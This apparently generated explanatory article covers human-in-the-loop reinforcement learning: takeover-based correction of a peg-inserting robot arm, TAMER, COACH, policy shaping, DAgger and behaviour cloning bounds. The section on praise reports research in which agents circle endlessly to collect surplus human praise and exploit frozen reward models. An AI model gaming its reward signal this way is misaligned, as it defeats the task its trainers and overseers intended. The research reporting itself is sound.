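# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning from ongoing human corrections

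## How an agent learns while a person keeps correcting it

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent while a person watches and responds to what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a program scores the results, and the agent learns to favour the actions that scored well. The person adds information that the score leaves out, by praising or criticising the agent, briefly taking control, or saying what it should have done. Researchers have applied these methods to robot arms, simulated cars, video-game characters and chat assistants.

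Researchers define human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning differently. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all reinforcement learning qualifies, since people define the problem, design the score and decide when the agent is ready. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, require that a user observe the agent's behaviour and give feedback that alters some part of the learning algorithm. Ongoing correction is narrower still. A correction is any response by which a person tries to change what the agent is doing, and it is ongoing when the person then responds to the changed agent.

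### A peg, a hole and a 3D mouse

*PAKT* (2026), by Johannsmeier and Narang of the chipmaker Nvidia, describes how a robot arm learned to insert a 3D-printed peg into a board while one person supervised. The matching hole was about 2 millimetres wider than the peg. In one version of the experiment, the supervisor held a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm when pushed or twisted.

Some human work came before any learning. The supervisor steered the arm through short trial runs and held down a button whenever the peg was properly in. That gave about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, enough to train a small image classifier that recognises a finished insertion. The supervisor then recorded 20 complete demonstrations. After that the loop began:

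1. Ten times a second, the policy (the neural network that chooses the arm's next movement) receives two wrist-camera images and the hand's position and speed, and outputs a small shift and rotation. One attempt lasts at most 150 such steps, or 15 seconds.
2. The supervisor watches for movements that are unsafe, out of line with the hole or simply a waste of time.
3. When one occurs, the supervisor holds down a button. The policy pauses and the arm follows the mouse until the supervisor lets go. This is an intervention, or takeover.
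4. The system stores each step: what the cameras showed, how the arm moved, what the classifier made of the result. Such a store is a replay buffer, and there are two of them. The policy's own steps go into the first. The supervisor's steps go into both, and the second buffer already holds the 20 demonstrations.
5. A separate learning program draws 128 records from each buffer at a time and adjusts the networks.
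6. After every 50 steps of motion, about five seconds, the arm receives the newest policy, and the supervisor is now watching a slightly different robot.

Human steps make up at least half of every training batch, even when the supervisor rarely intervenes, because the second of the two buffers contains only human steps.

The learning method comes from HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues built for tasks such as fitting memory cards and timing belts (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). On the peg task, the trained policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts, taking 2.25 seconds on average. Training took 2,690 interventions in total, compared with 6,276 when the same learning algorithm and mouse were used with HIL-SERL's original motor controller. These figures come from one trained supervisor and a single run with each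 controller, but they suggest that the number of corrections is not a pure measure of how well an algorithm learns.

### The vocabulary, with the peg as example

The *state* is where the arm, peg and hole are at one moment and how they are moving. The policy receives only a partial observation of the state, from its two cameras and its motion sensors. The supervisor can look at the table from any side, so a correction may depend on something missing from that observation. An *action* is one of the small movements. The *reward* $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, here 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

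The *return* is the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Johannsmeier and Narang set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.97, so if an attempt ends at the first success, a reward given only for success still favours speed. An insertion at step 22 is worth $0.97^{22}\approx 0.51$, and one at step 39 is worth about 0.30.

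A *value function* predicts return. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the arm follows policy $\pi$ from there, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the arm first makes movement $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The value is higher when the peg is directly over the hole than when it is wedged against the rim. The network that estimates $Q$ is called the *critic*. The *advantage* of an action, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. For example, if the peg is a little left of the hole and the policy's usual movements from there are worth 0.40 on average, a nudge to the right worth 0.48 has an advantage of 0.08.

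An *on-policy* method learns only from actions that the current policy chose, and discards them once the policy has changed. An *off-policy* method can also use old actions and other people's. The peg robot needs the second kind, because a mouse command is by definition something the policy did not choose. Leaving out some refinements, training pulls the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

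where $s'$ is the state that followed. Only $a'$, the imagined next action, has to come from the current policy. The recorded action $a$ can be anyone's, so the critic can learn what a human nudge was worth from where it left the peg.

### Who is at the controls

Two things about the supervisor matter to the learner: when they act and what they do. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, represent these by a gating function $g$, the probability that the human takes over, and a human policy $\pi_h$, which chooses the human's actions. With $\pi_\theta$ for the agent's policy and $\tau$ for the last stretch of states and actions, the behaviour that ends up in the records is

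$$\pi'(a\mid s_t,\tau)=g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a\mid\tau)+\bigl(1-g(\tau)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$$

The history $\tau$ is included because a supervisor may react to several seconds of fumbling rather than to a single bad movement. In the older *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person supervised a learning car, and $g$ depended only on the state. It was 1 when the driver judged the car to be outside a set of safe states and 0 otherwise. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lets the decision depend on both the state and the action the agent is about to take.

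The formula adds probabilities rather than averaging commands. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the supervisor would pass it on the right, the mixture goes left or right, whereas an averaged command would drive straight into it. Some systems do blend commands. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a method for correcting robots with many-fingered hands, offers both full takeover and a mode in which the policy stays in charge and the human input adds a small adjustment. In that mode, the robot executes a movement that neither the policy nor the person proposed, and the dataset stores that movement.

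The robot can also set $g$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts human-gated takeover with robot-gated requests, in which the robot asks for help at states that look unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. In DAgger, an early algorithm of this family, a weighted coin toss sets $g$. The human policy $\pi_h$ can include bad actions at some steps. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, the operator can steer the robot into rare failures on purpose so that the policy has to learn to recover. The average of $g$ over time steps is the intervention rate. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system that automates part of the intervening, also bases this rate on the number of human-controlled steps.

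The policy and the supervisor produce the resulting data together. One record might show the peg tilted against the rim. The policy tilted it, which a supervisor working alone would seldom have done. The next few records show the supervisor freeing the peg, which the policy might not have managed in the rest of the attempt. The buffer therefore contains many beginnings of mistakes but few of their consequences. Peng and colleagues point out a related gap. During a takeover, only the human's action reaches the environment, so nobody observes the state that the overruled action would have produced.

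This matters on the day the supervisor leaves. The policy then meets the states its own behaviour leads to, including those that takeovers used to cut short, and the gap between these and the training data is called distribution shift. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, proved a limit on it. Write $d_{\pi'}$ and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ for the discounted share of time that the mixture and the agent alone spend in each state. Rearranged into the notation above, their theorem reads

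$$\lVert d_{\pi'}-d_{\pi_\theta}\rVert_1\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'}}\Bigl[g(s)\,\lVert\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1\Bigr]$$

Only steps where the human is in control and would act differently from the agent add to the right-hand side, so the limit tightens as interventions become rarer or the two policies come to agree. However, the limit is numerically weak. With the peg robot's discount of 0.97, the factor in front is about 32, while the distance on the left can never exceed 2. If the human and agent disagree completely whenever the human has control, the theorem guarantees nothing once the human controls about 3% of steps. It also assumes that the teacher's policy stays fixed and that the teacher decides whether to intervene from the current state alone, conditions that a person is unlikely to meet.

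### What makes the correction ongoing

If the supervisor had recorded the 20 demonstrations, trained a policy to copy them and then stopped, this would have been behaviour cloning, in which the policy's behaviour has no effect on the data. Training on human comparisons can also use fixed data. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses an offline procedure in which an initial language model writes several answers to each prompt, people state their preferences, and a reward model learns from this fixed log. In the online procedure, each new policy writes the answers that people judge next.

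The form of the feedback does not settle which case one is in. Pairwise comparison has become so common that, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, remark, many people treat it as synonymous with learning from human feedback, yet a team can collect comparisons once or without end. What counts is the direction of influence. One-off training runs from data $D$ to policy $\pi$ and stops. Ongoing correction runs

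$$\pi_1\to D_1\to\pi_2\to D_2\to\cdots$$

where $D_k$ holds the corrections that people gave to $\pi_k$, and each update may use everything gathered so far.

Experiments show that the policy affects how often people correct it, and that their corrections affect the next policy. Luo and colleagues report that supervisors intervene often at the start and less as the policy improves. Kelly and colleagues planned to collect 2,000 new human labels in each of five training rounds, but collected fewer in the last because by then the car kept out of unsafe situations by itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of how corrections affect the next policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games while people compared short clips of the agents' current behaviour. Collecting the comparisons during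 training improved performance and kept the agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This is because an agent that optimises a frozen reward model drifts towards behaviour that nobody has compared, where the model's reward estimates are unreliable. New comparisons cover that behaviour.

A log of takeovers records how a supervisor responded to one policy's mistakes, so researchers cannot use it in place of the supervisor to test a different algorithm, which will make different mistakes. Because live experiments are slow and expensive, much of the field develops its methods on simulated humans instead, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the usual simulations match real people poorly.

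### Borderline cases

An emergency stop that never enters training changes what the robot does now but not its next policy. In *UniIntervene++*, the supervisor uses one mouse for both corrective actions and safety overrides, and the override is an external safety layer. A stop can easily affect training, whether by accident or by design. If the interrupted attempt stays in the replay buffer with a reward of zero, the learner trains on a failure that the stop cut short. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites a deliberate case, a navigation robot from 2020 whose designers trained a model to predict where a user would halt it so that the robot could avoid those places.

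A company that logs complaints about its assistant and retrains it every week is running the full loop, though slowly, provided the complaints concern the version in use and the retrained version goes back to the people who complain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a similar periodic scheme for language models. After each period, the scheme retrains the model from its original weights on all the feedback so far, and the new policy produces the answers for the next batch of judgements. This is still a loop because the new data depend on the latest policy. If the company instead retrains once and then freezes the assistant, it is doing one-off training. Shorter periods increase the gain over one-off training but require training more models.

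A correction given only in a chat changes an assistant's behaviour without changing its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. If a user asks for distances in kilometres, the assistant gives them that way until the conversation ends, because the conversation is part of what it observes. The next chat begins without the correction. It becomes part of the learning loop once the assistant is trained on the transcript. A saved note that the assistant reads at the start of every later chat is harder to classify. The correction persists while the network stays the same, so whether the policy has changed depends on whether the notes count as part of it.

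## Praise and criticism as a training signal

A supervisor can judge the robot's behaviour by pressing a "good" or "bad" button instead of taking over the controls to show it a better movement. This evaluative feedback requires less skill, since someone who could never fly a helicopter can still tell a good landing from a bad one. But the learner has to interpret it. "Good" might be a score for the action, a sign that the action was better than usual, or a sign that it was the right one. Researchers have built an algorithm on each of these interpretations, and the same button presses can lead to different behaviour depending on which one the algorithm uses.

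### A score to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They assume that the trainer has in mind a function $H(s,a)$, the amount of praise or criticism that action $a$ deserves in state $s$. Each button press is a sample of that function, so the agent can learn an estimate $\hat H$ by ordinary regression. With $h$ for the verdict as a number and $\alpha$ for the step size, the simplest version of the update is

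$$\hat H(s,a)\leftarrow \hat H(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[h-\hat H(s,a)\bigr]$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, $\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$. If the trainer presses nothing, the estimate does not change, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied with the result and stopped giving feedback.

A TAMER agent does not plan ahead, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already done the planning, since a person who approves of a move in Tetris has considered how it affects the rest of the game. The agent does not need random exploration either. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps criticising it until the estimate for that action drops below the estimate for another, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer has not thought of the best action.

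Delay complicates the regression. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could judge each placement. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gather speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and several actions had gone by before anyone could press a key. TAMER therefore spreads each verdict over the recent past. The designer chooses a probability density $p(x)$ for the person's reaction time $x$, and a step that lasted from $t_2$ to $t_1$ seconds before the press receives the credit

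$$c=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}p(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer gives feedback just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent compares the feedback with its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps and uses the error to adjust the model.

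Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, the agents of 19 trainers outperformed a conventional learner tuned for long-run results for about five episodes, after which the two were comparable. Human feedback therefore sped up early learning but did not improve eventual performance. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods now used to train language models, counts TAMER among the first similar approaches.

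### Why agents go round in circles to collect praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that treating praise as ordinary reward and having the agent maximise the total over time can go badly wrong, because people praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game. Knox and Stone also cite an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of verdicts were positive.

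Suppose now that a robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by walking in a circle, while the route to the goal takes ten steps and the trainer gives 1 for each. Reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the praise. At a discount factor of 0.99 the circle is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^{t}\times 0.5=50$$

and the route to the goal is worth only about 9.6. The agent that maximises its return never arrives. At a discount factor of 0.7 the circle is worth about 1.7 and the route about 3.2, so the agent goes to the goal. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

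Knox and Stone looked in two ways for loops of behaviour that earn net praise. They first took the 19 models of human praise from the Mountain Car study and had a conventional reinforcement learner maximise each one. With no discounting, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and the five agents the researchers inspected were all driving in circuits. Those trainers had taught a short-sighted agent, however, and might have judged a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze, and the discount factor was applied during the teaching itself. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with net praise.

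The trainers adapted. Most trainers with the most far-sighted agents criticised more than they praised, and one trainer in a middle group wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly criticised still left a loop somewhere in the maze that gave the agent net positive reward.

TAMER avoids the loops by ignoring future reward, so the trainer has to judge every stage of the task. Knox and Stone found another remedy. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start, and the learner treated this as one more step of an endless task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. Far-sighted agents then learned well, and they learned something about the goal itself. When the experimenters blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents trained at a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while no agent trained at a discount factor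 below 0.9 did. The remedy worked in a maze small enough for the agent to recalculate every cell's value about 40 times per move. Performance dropped sharply with a method that mostly updated nearby cells, which is closer to what larger tasks allow. Knox and Stone suspect that surplus praise made familiar cells look better than cells the agent had never reached.

### A comparison with what the agent usually does

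TAMER's regression assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone already doubted this in 2009, and guessed that trainers would expect more as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way in two episodes. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

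Participants praised or criticized the same step from the same square depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild shock) and 50 (praise and treats). In the third and last episode, every dog took the detour. The average for the first step of that episode was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

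MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's praise or criticism estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. In the peg example of the previous section, a nudge to the right was worth 0.48 when the policy's average was 0.40, so its advantage was 0.08. Once the policy always nudges right, its average is also 0.48 and the advantage is zero. If the policy later settles on a movement worth 0.55, the nudge has an advantage of −0.07. A trainer who follows this pattern praises, then ignores, then criticises the nudge, even though their view of the task hasn't changed.

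Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the verdict $f$ directly to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Praise moves the policy along the gradient, which makes the action more likely. Criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. In COACH, the person supplies the number $f$, which comes from a learned critic in a standard actor-critic method.

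COACH is called "convergent" because of a known result about policy gradients. The gradient of expected return weights each action's change in probability by its value $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Subtracting the same amount from every action's value leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, can therefore replace the value. If people's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH's updates follow the gradient of expected return on average, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

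It is less certain whether people's feedback actually equals the advantage. A trainer would need to know the agent's policy to report the advantage exactly, but in practice can only estimate that policy by watching the agent. The dog experiment partly supports the idea. When an alright dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, but participants scored it clearly below zero and no higher than a good dog that had got worse. They seem to have judged the dog against both the task they had in mind and its own past behaviour.

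MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, a co-author, pressed buttons worth +1, −1 or +4. The program applied this feedback to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also applied the feedback to the actions before that one, using a decaying record called an eligibility trace. The trace lost half its strength in about half a second for +1 and −1 but took nearly four minutes to do so for +4, so one press of +4 could reinforce a whole sequence. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

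One failure shows the difference between the two readings. The trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it drove forward. The press was a smaller number than the robot had predicted, so the regression lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving. In COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. The comparison was qualitative and used a single expert trainer, in a scenario the researchers constructed to expose the problem.

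### Evidence that the action was right

Both algorithms so far use the size of the verdict. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, discard it and keep only "right" or "wrong". They assume that the teacher knows the best action but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability $C$, the teacher's consistency. Let $\Delta$ be the number of approvals of an action in a state minus the number of disapprovals. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any feedback, Bayes' rule gives

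$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For $C=0.8$ and $\Delta=2$, the probability is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)\approx 0.94$. For $C=0.5$, it is 0.5 for any $\Delta$, because the teacher's feedback is no better than chance. For $C=0.4$ and $\Delta=2$, it is $0.16/(0.16+0.36)\approx 0.31$. This teacher is wrong more often than right, so two approvals are evidence against the action, and two disapprovals would raise its probability to 0.69.

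An unreliable teacher is therefore still useful, but only if the agent knows the value of $C$. Suppose the true value is 0.4 and the agent assumes 0.8. After 50 verdicts on the correct action, $\Delta$ will be about −10. The agent will then estimate the chance that the action is right at about one in a million, and more feedback will lower that estimate further.

The agent can learn from an ordinary task reward at the same time. It estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best, multiplies this by the probability from the feedback, and rescales the results to sum to one. In states without feedback, it relies only on its own experience.

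Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, with a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 meant that a method performed as well as reinforcement learning without a teacher. When the teacher gave feedback on every Pac-Man move without error, Advise scored 0.77, and a method that added the feedback to the task reward scored 0.54. When the teacher gave feedback on one move in ten, Advise scored about zero and the reward method scored −0.47, worse than having no teacher. With feedback on half the moves and a consistency of 0.8, a method that used the feedback to bias the choice of action outperformed Advise in Pac-Man, but not in Frogger. In Frogger, adding the feedback to the reward could also trap the agent in endless loops when feedback was rare or inconsistent, much as Knox and Stone would predict.

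Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers and set $C$ to 0.7. On two Pac-Man boards, agents averaged 426 and 354 points without a teacher, 444 and 372 with a simulated one, and 462 and 413 with people. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, whereas people approved of several ways to win. However, the volunteers judged recorded games that the experimenters had played, so their verdicts could not respond to the learner's progress. The study supports using the formula with a fixed set of verdicts, but did not test it with a teacher whose standards change.

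### One sequence of verdicts, read three ways

Imagine that the peg robot has jammed the peg against the rim and can either wiggle it or lift it and realign. Early in training the robot realigns badly, so wiggling is the better choice and the supervisor praises wiggling three times. The supervisor doesn't respond to the next wiggle. By then the robot has become good at realigning, and the supervisor criticises the next two wiggles. The supervisor has not yet judged lifting.

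The table shows the effect of these verdicts under each of the three updates, counting praise as +1 and criticism as −1. TAMER starts every estimate at zero, uses a step size of 0.2 and makes no update on silence. COACH uses a step size of 1 and has a single parameter that sets the odds of wiggling. Policy shaping uses $C=0.8$ and, for simplicity, no task reward.

| Verdict on wiggling | TAMER: predicted verdict | COACH: chance of wiggling | Policy shaping: chance of wiggling |
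|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| good | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| good | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| good | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| silence | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| bad | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| bad | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The TAMER robot now lifts the peg every time, because it predicts −0.05 for wiggling and zero for lifting. The COACH robot still wiggles about two times in three, and the policy-shaping robot four times in five. Each would need two more criticisms before lifting became more likely than wiggling.

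In this example, TAMER learns the right behaviour only because its estimate gives more weight to recent feedback. If the supervisor had given the two criticisms by accident, policy shaping would have worked best, because it treats early and late feedback as equal evidence about a fixed fact. COACH is the only one of the three whose theory allows for a supervisor who is right to praise wiggling at first and right to criticise it later, but it learns slowly here. Although the criticisms were full strength, each piece of feedback on an action changes the policy little when the policy already favours that action. In live training, the three robots would also soon receive different feedback, because the supervisor can't judge wiggling in a robot that has stopped doing it.

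### Tapering praise, silence and shifting standards

People also give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that several earlier studies had found this, and that trainers may be responding to the agent's improvement or getting tired. Fatigue cannot explain the dog experiment's results, because all three groups trained for the same three short episodes, yet one tended to praise the step that the other two tended to criticise. A third explanation comes from the 2009 Tetris study, where most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because, they said, they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

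An algorithm needs a rule for how to treat a trainer's silence. The original TAMER ignores it, as do COACH and Advise. Knox and Stone, in their later maze experiments, updated the model at every step whether or not the trainer had responded. This pulls the estimate for a well-learned action back towards zero once the trainer stops praising it.

In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers gave no verdict on about 30% of moves, and the agents learned better when the algorithm counted those silences as approval. This held even when the experimenters had told volunteers that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. The recorded games contained mostly sensible moves, though, so treating every move as approved would also have helped somewhat. When the experimenters told people that silence would count as approval, their feedback became less useful, and the agents'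 average scores fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a trainer's praise and criticism. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a replacement for the task reward, and policy shaping and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy or its gradient. The 2024 system GUIDE returned to using live numerical ratings directly as reward. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on GUIDE, this worked better than earlier approaches on difficult visual tasks. That result is compatible with the praise-collecting loops, which arise when a far-sighted agent receives surplus praise in a task that ends at the goal.

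*Pref-GUIDE* addresses the shifting standards by comparing ratings only within a short stretch of time and recording which moment the trainer rated higher. If a trainer becomes stricter over an hour, two ratings a few seconds apart still share nearly the same standard, so their order remains informative even when their absolute values are not. The comparison may not fully remove policy dependence. If ratings behave like advantages, a trainer can rate a modest improvement in a hopeless position above a routine move in a good one, and a model trained on the order would then prefer the hopeless position.

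People may prefer to say more than "good" or "bad". Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had ten students judge a Mountain Car agent's last action and ten others tell it which way to accelerate next. The students giving advice responded almost twice as often per opportunity and were more accurate. With ten people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The task also favoured advice, because the experimenters had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. Without that explanation, a person might not know the right move but could still judge the result.

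## Imitating the corrective action

When a supervisor frees a jammed peg, each step records what the robot observed and what the person did in response. The most direct way to use this data is to train the policy to predict the person's action. This requires no reward function or interpretation of praise, and each correction gives the robot a better action as well as a sign that its own was bad. But errors in imitation lead the policy into situations the person never faced, and even perfect imitation would reproduce the person's bad corrections.

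### How small errors grow

The first problem is easiest to see in behaviour cloning, where the policy trains once on recorded demonstrations. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. In the states that the human visits, the clone picks a different action from the human with probability $\varepsilon$. In the worst kind of task, the first mistake leads to a state that no demonstration covers, the clone never finds its way back, and every step from then on costs 1. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most

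$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\varepsilon=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

The cost can therefore grow with the square of the task length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound $J(\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+T^2\varepsilon$, where $\pi_h$ is the human's policy, and points to tasks in which the extra cost grows this fast.

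Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, so the clone gets 99 actions in 100 right. If it makes each mistake independently and never recovers, its expected cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)\approx 37$. In a 200-step task, the expected cost is about 114. The general bound is looser, since it allows an extra cost of 100 in the 100-step task, which is the most that any policy could incur.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

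Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect human actions in the states where the learner actually ends up. It works in rounds:

1. The human performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The current policy attempts the task. In round $i$, the human's choice replaces the policy's at each step with probability $\beta_i$.
3. The human labels every state along the way with the action they would have taken, whether or not the robot carried it out.
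4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. After $N$ rounds, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, the human controls everything in the first round and nothing afterwards. Ross and colleagues found that this often worked best.

The benefit depends on how much one mistake costs. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If a person can free a wedged peg in three steps, $u$ is about 3. Now let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a run in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the human finishes the task. The gap between learner and human then splits into $T$ pieces:

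$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_h)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\bigr]\le uT\varepsilon$$

Each bracket is the number of extra steps lost by letting the learner choose one more action before the human takes over. It is zero when the learner and the human would choose the same action and at most $u$ when they differ, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$. With $u=3$, the bound is 3 lost steps for the 100-step task and 6 for the 200-step task, compared with 37 and 114 for the clone that never recovers. If the arm can knock the peg off the table, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

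This comparison favors DAgger, because $\varepsilon$ now means the error rate in the learner's own states. A DAgger policy has to fit both the human's demonstrations and the states that every earlier policy visited. If its error rate in its own states is 0.03, the bound rises from 3 to 9.

The full theorem also requires the training loss to be bounded and strongly convex (curving upwards like a bowl around a single minimum), which is not generally true of neural networks. The human's share of control must also shrink quickly over the rounds. With unlimited attempts in each round, roughly $uT$ rounds are enough for one of the policies to come within $uT\varepsilon_N$ of the human, plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over all the states visited. With a fixed number of attempts per round, the number of rounds needed grows as $u^2T^2$,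 which is 90,000 in the example. The main tests of HG-DAgger and Sirius, two systems described below, used five rounds and three, so the theorems help explain why the method can work but do not guarantee that it worked in those tests.

### When cloning does just as well

The difference between $T^2$ and $T$ became a standard argument for keeping the human in the loop. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this difference comes from how earlier researchers analysed cloning. The older analysis counts how often the clone's action differs from the human's. Foster and colleagues study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which most practitioners already use. This loss is $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$, so it is zero when the policy gives the human's action probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

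Suppose that the human always acts the same way in a given state and that the set $\Pi$ of policies the learner can represent includes the human's. Let $R$ be the largest possible total cost of an episode. After $n$ complete demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_h)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The task length $T$ does not appear explicitly in the bound. If costs can build up at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound is linear in $T$, as good as DAgger's. If the only cost is a single failure at the end, the bound does not depend on $T$.

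The proof uses the chance that the clone departs from the human at least once in an episode. Until the first departure, both see the same states, so this chance is the same whether the states come from the human's driving or the clone's. A departure can reduce the episode's return by at most $R$.

Ross and colleagues' bound still holds for a given $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ may change as tasks get longer. If a clone has a 10% chance of slipping somewhere in an episode, whatever the episode's length, and the slips are spread evenly, its error rate per step is about 0.001 in a 100-step task and 0.0001 in a 1,000-step task. $T^2\varepsilon$ then rises from 10 to 100, so the cost bound grows linearly with task length in this example.

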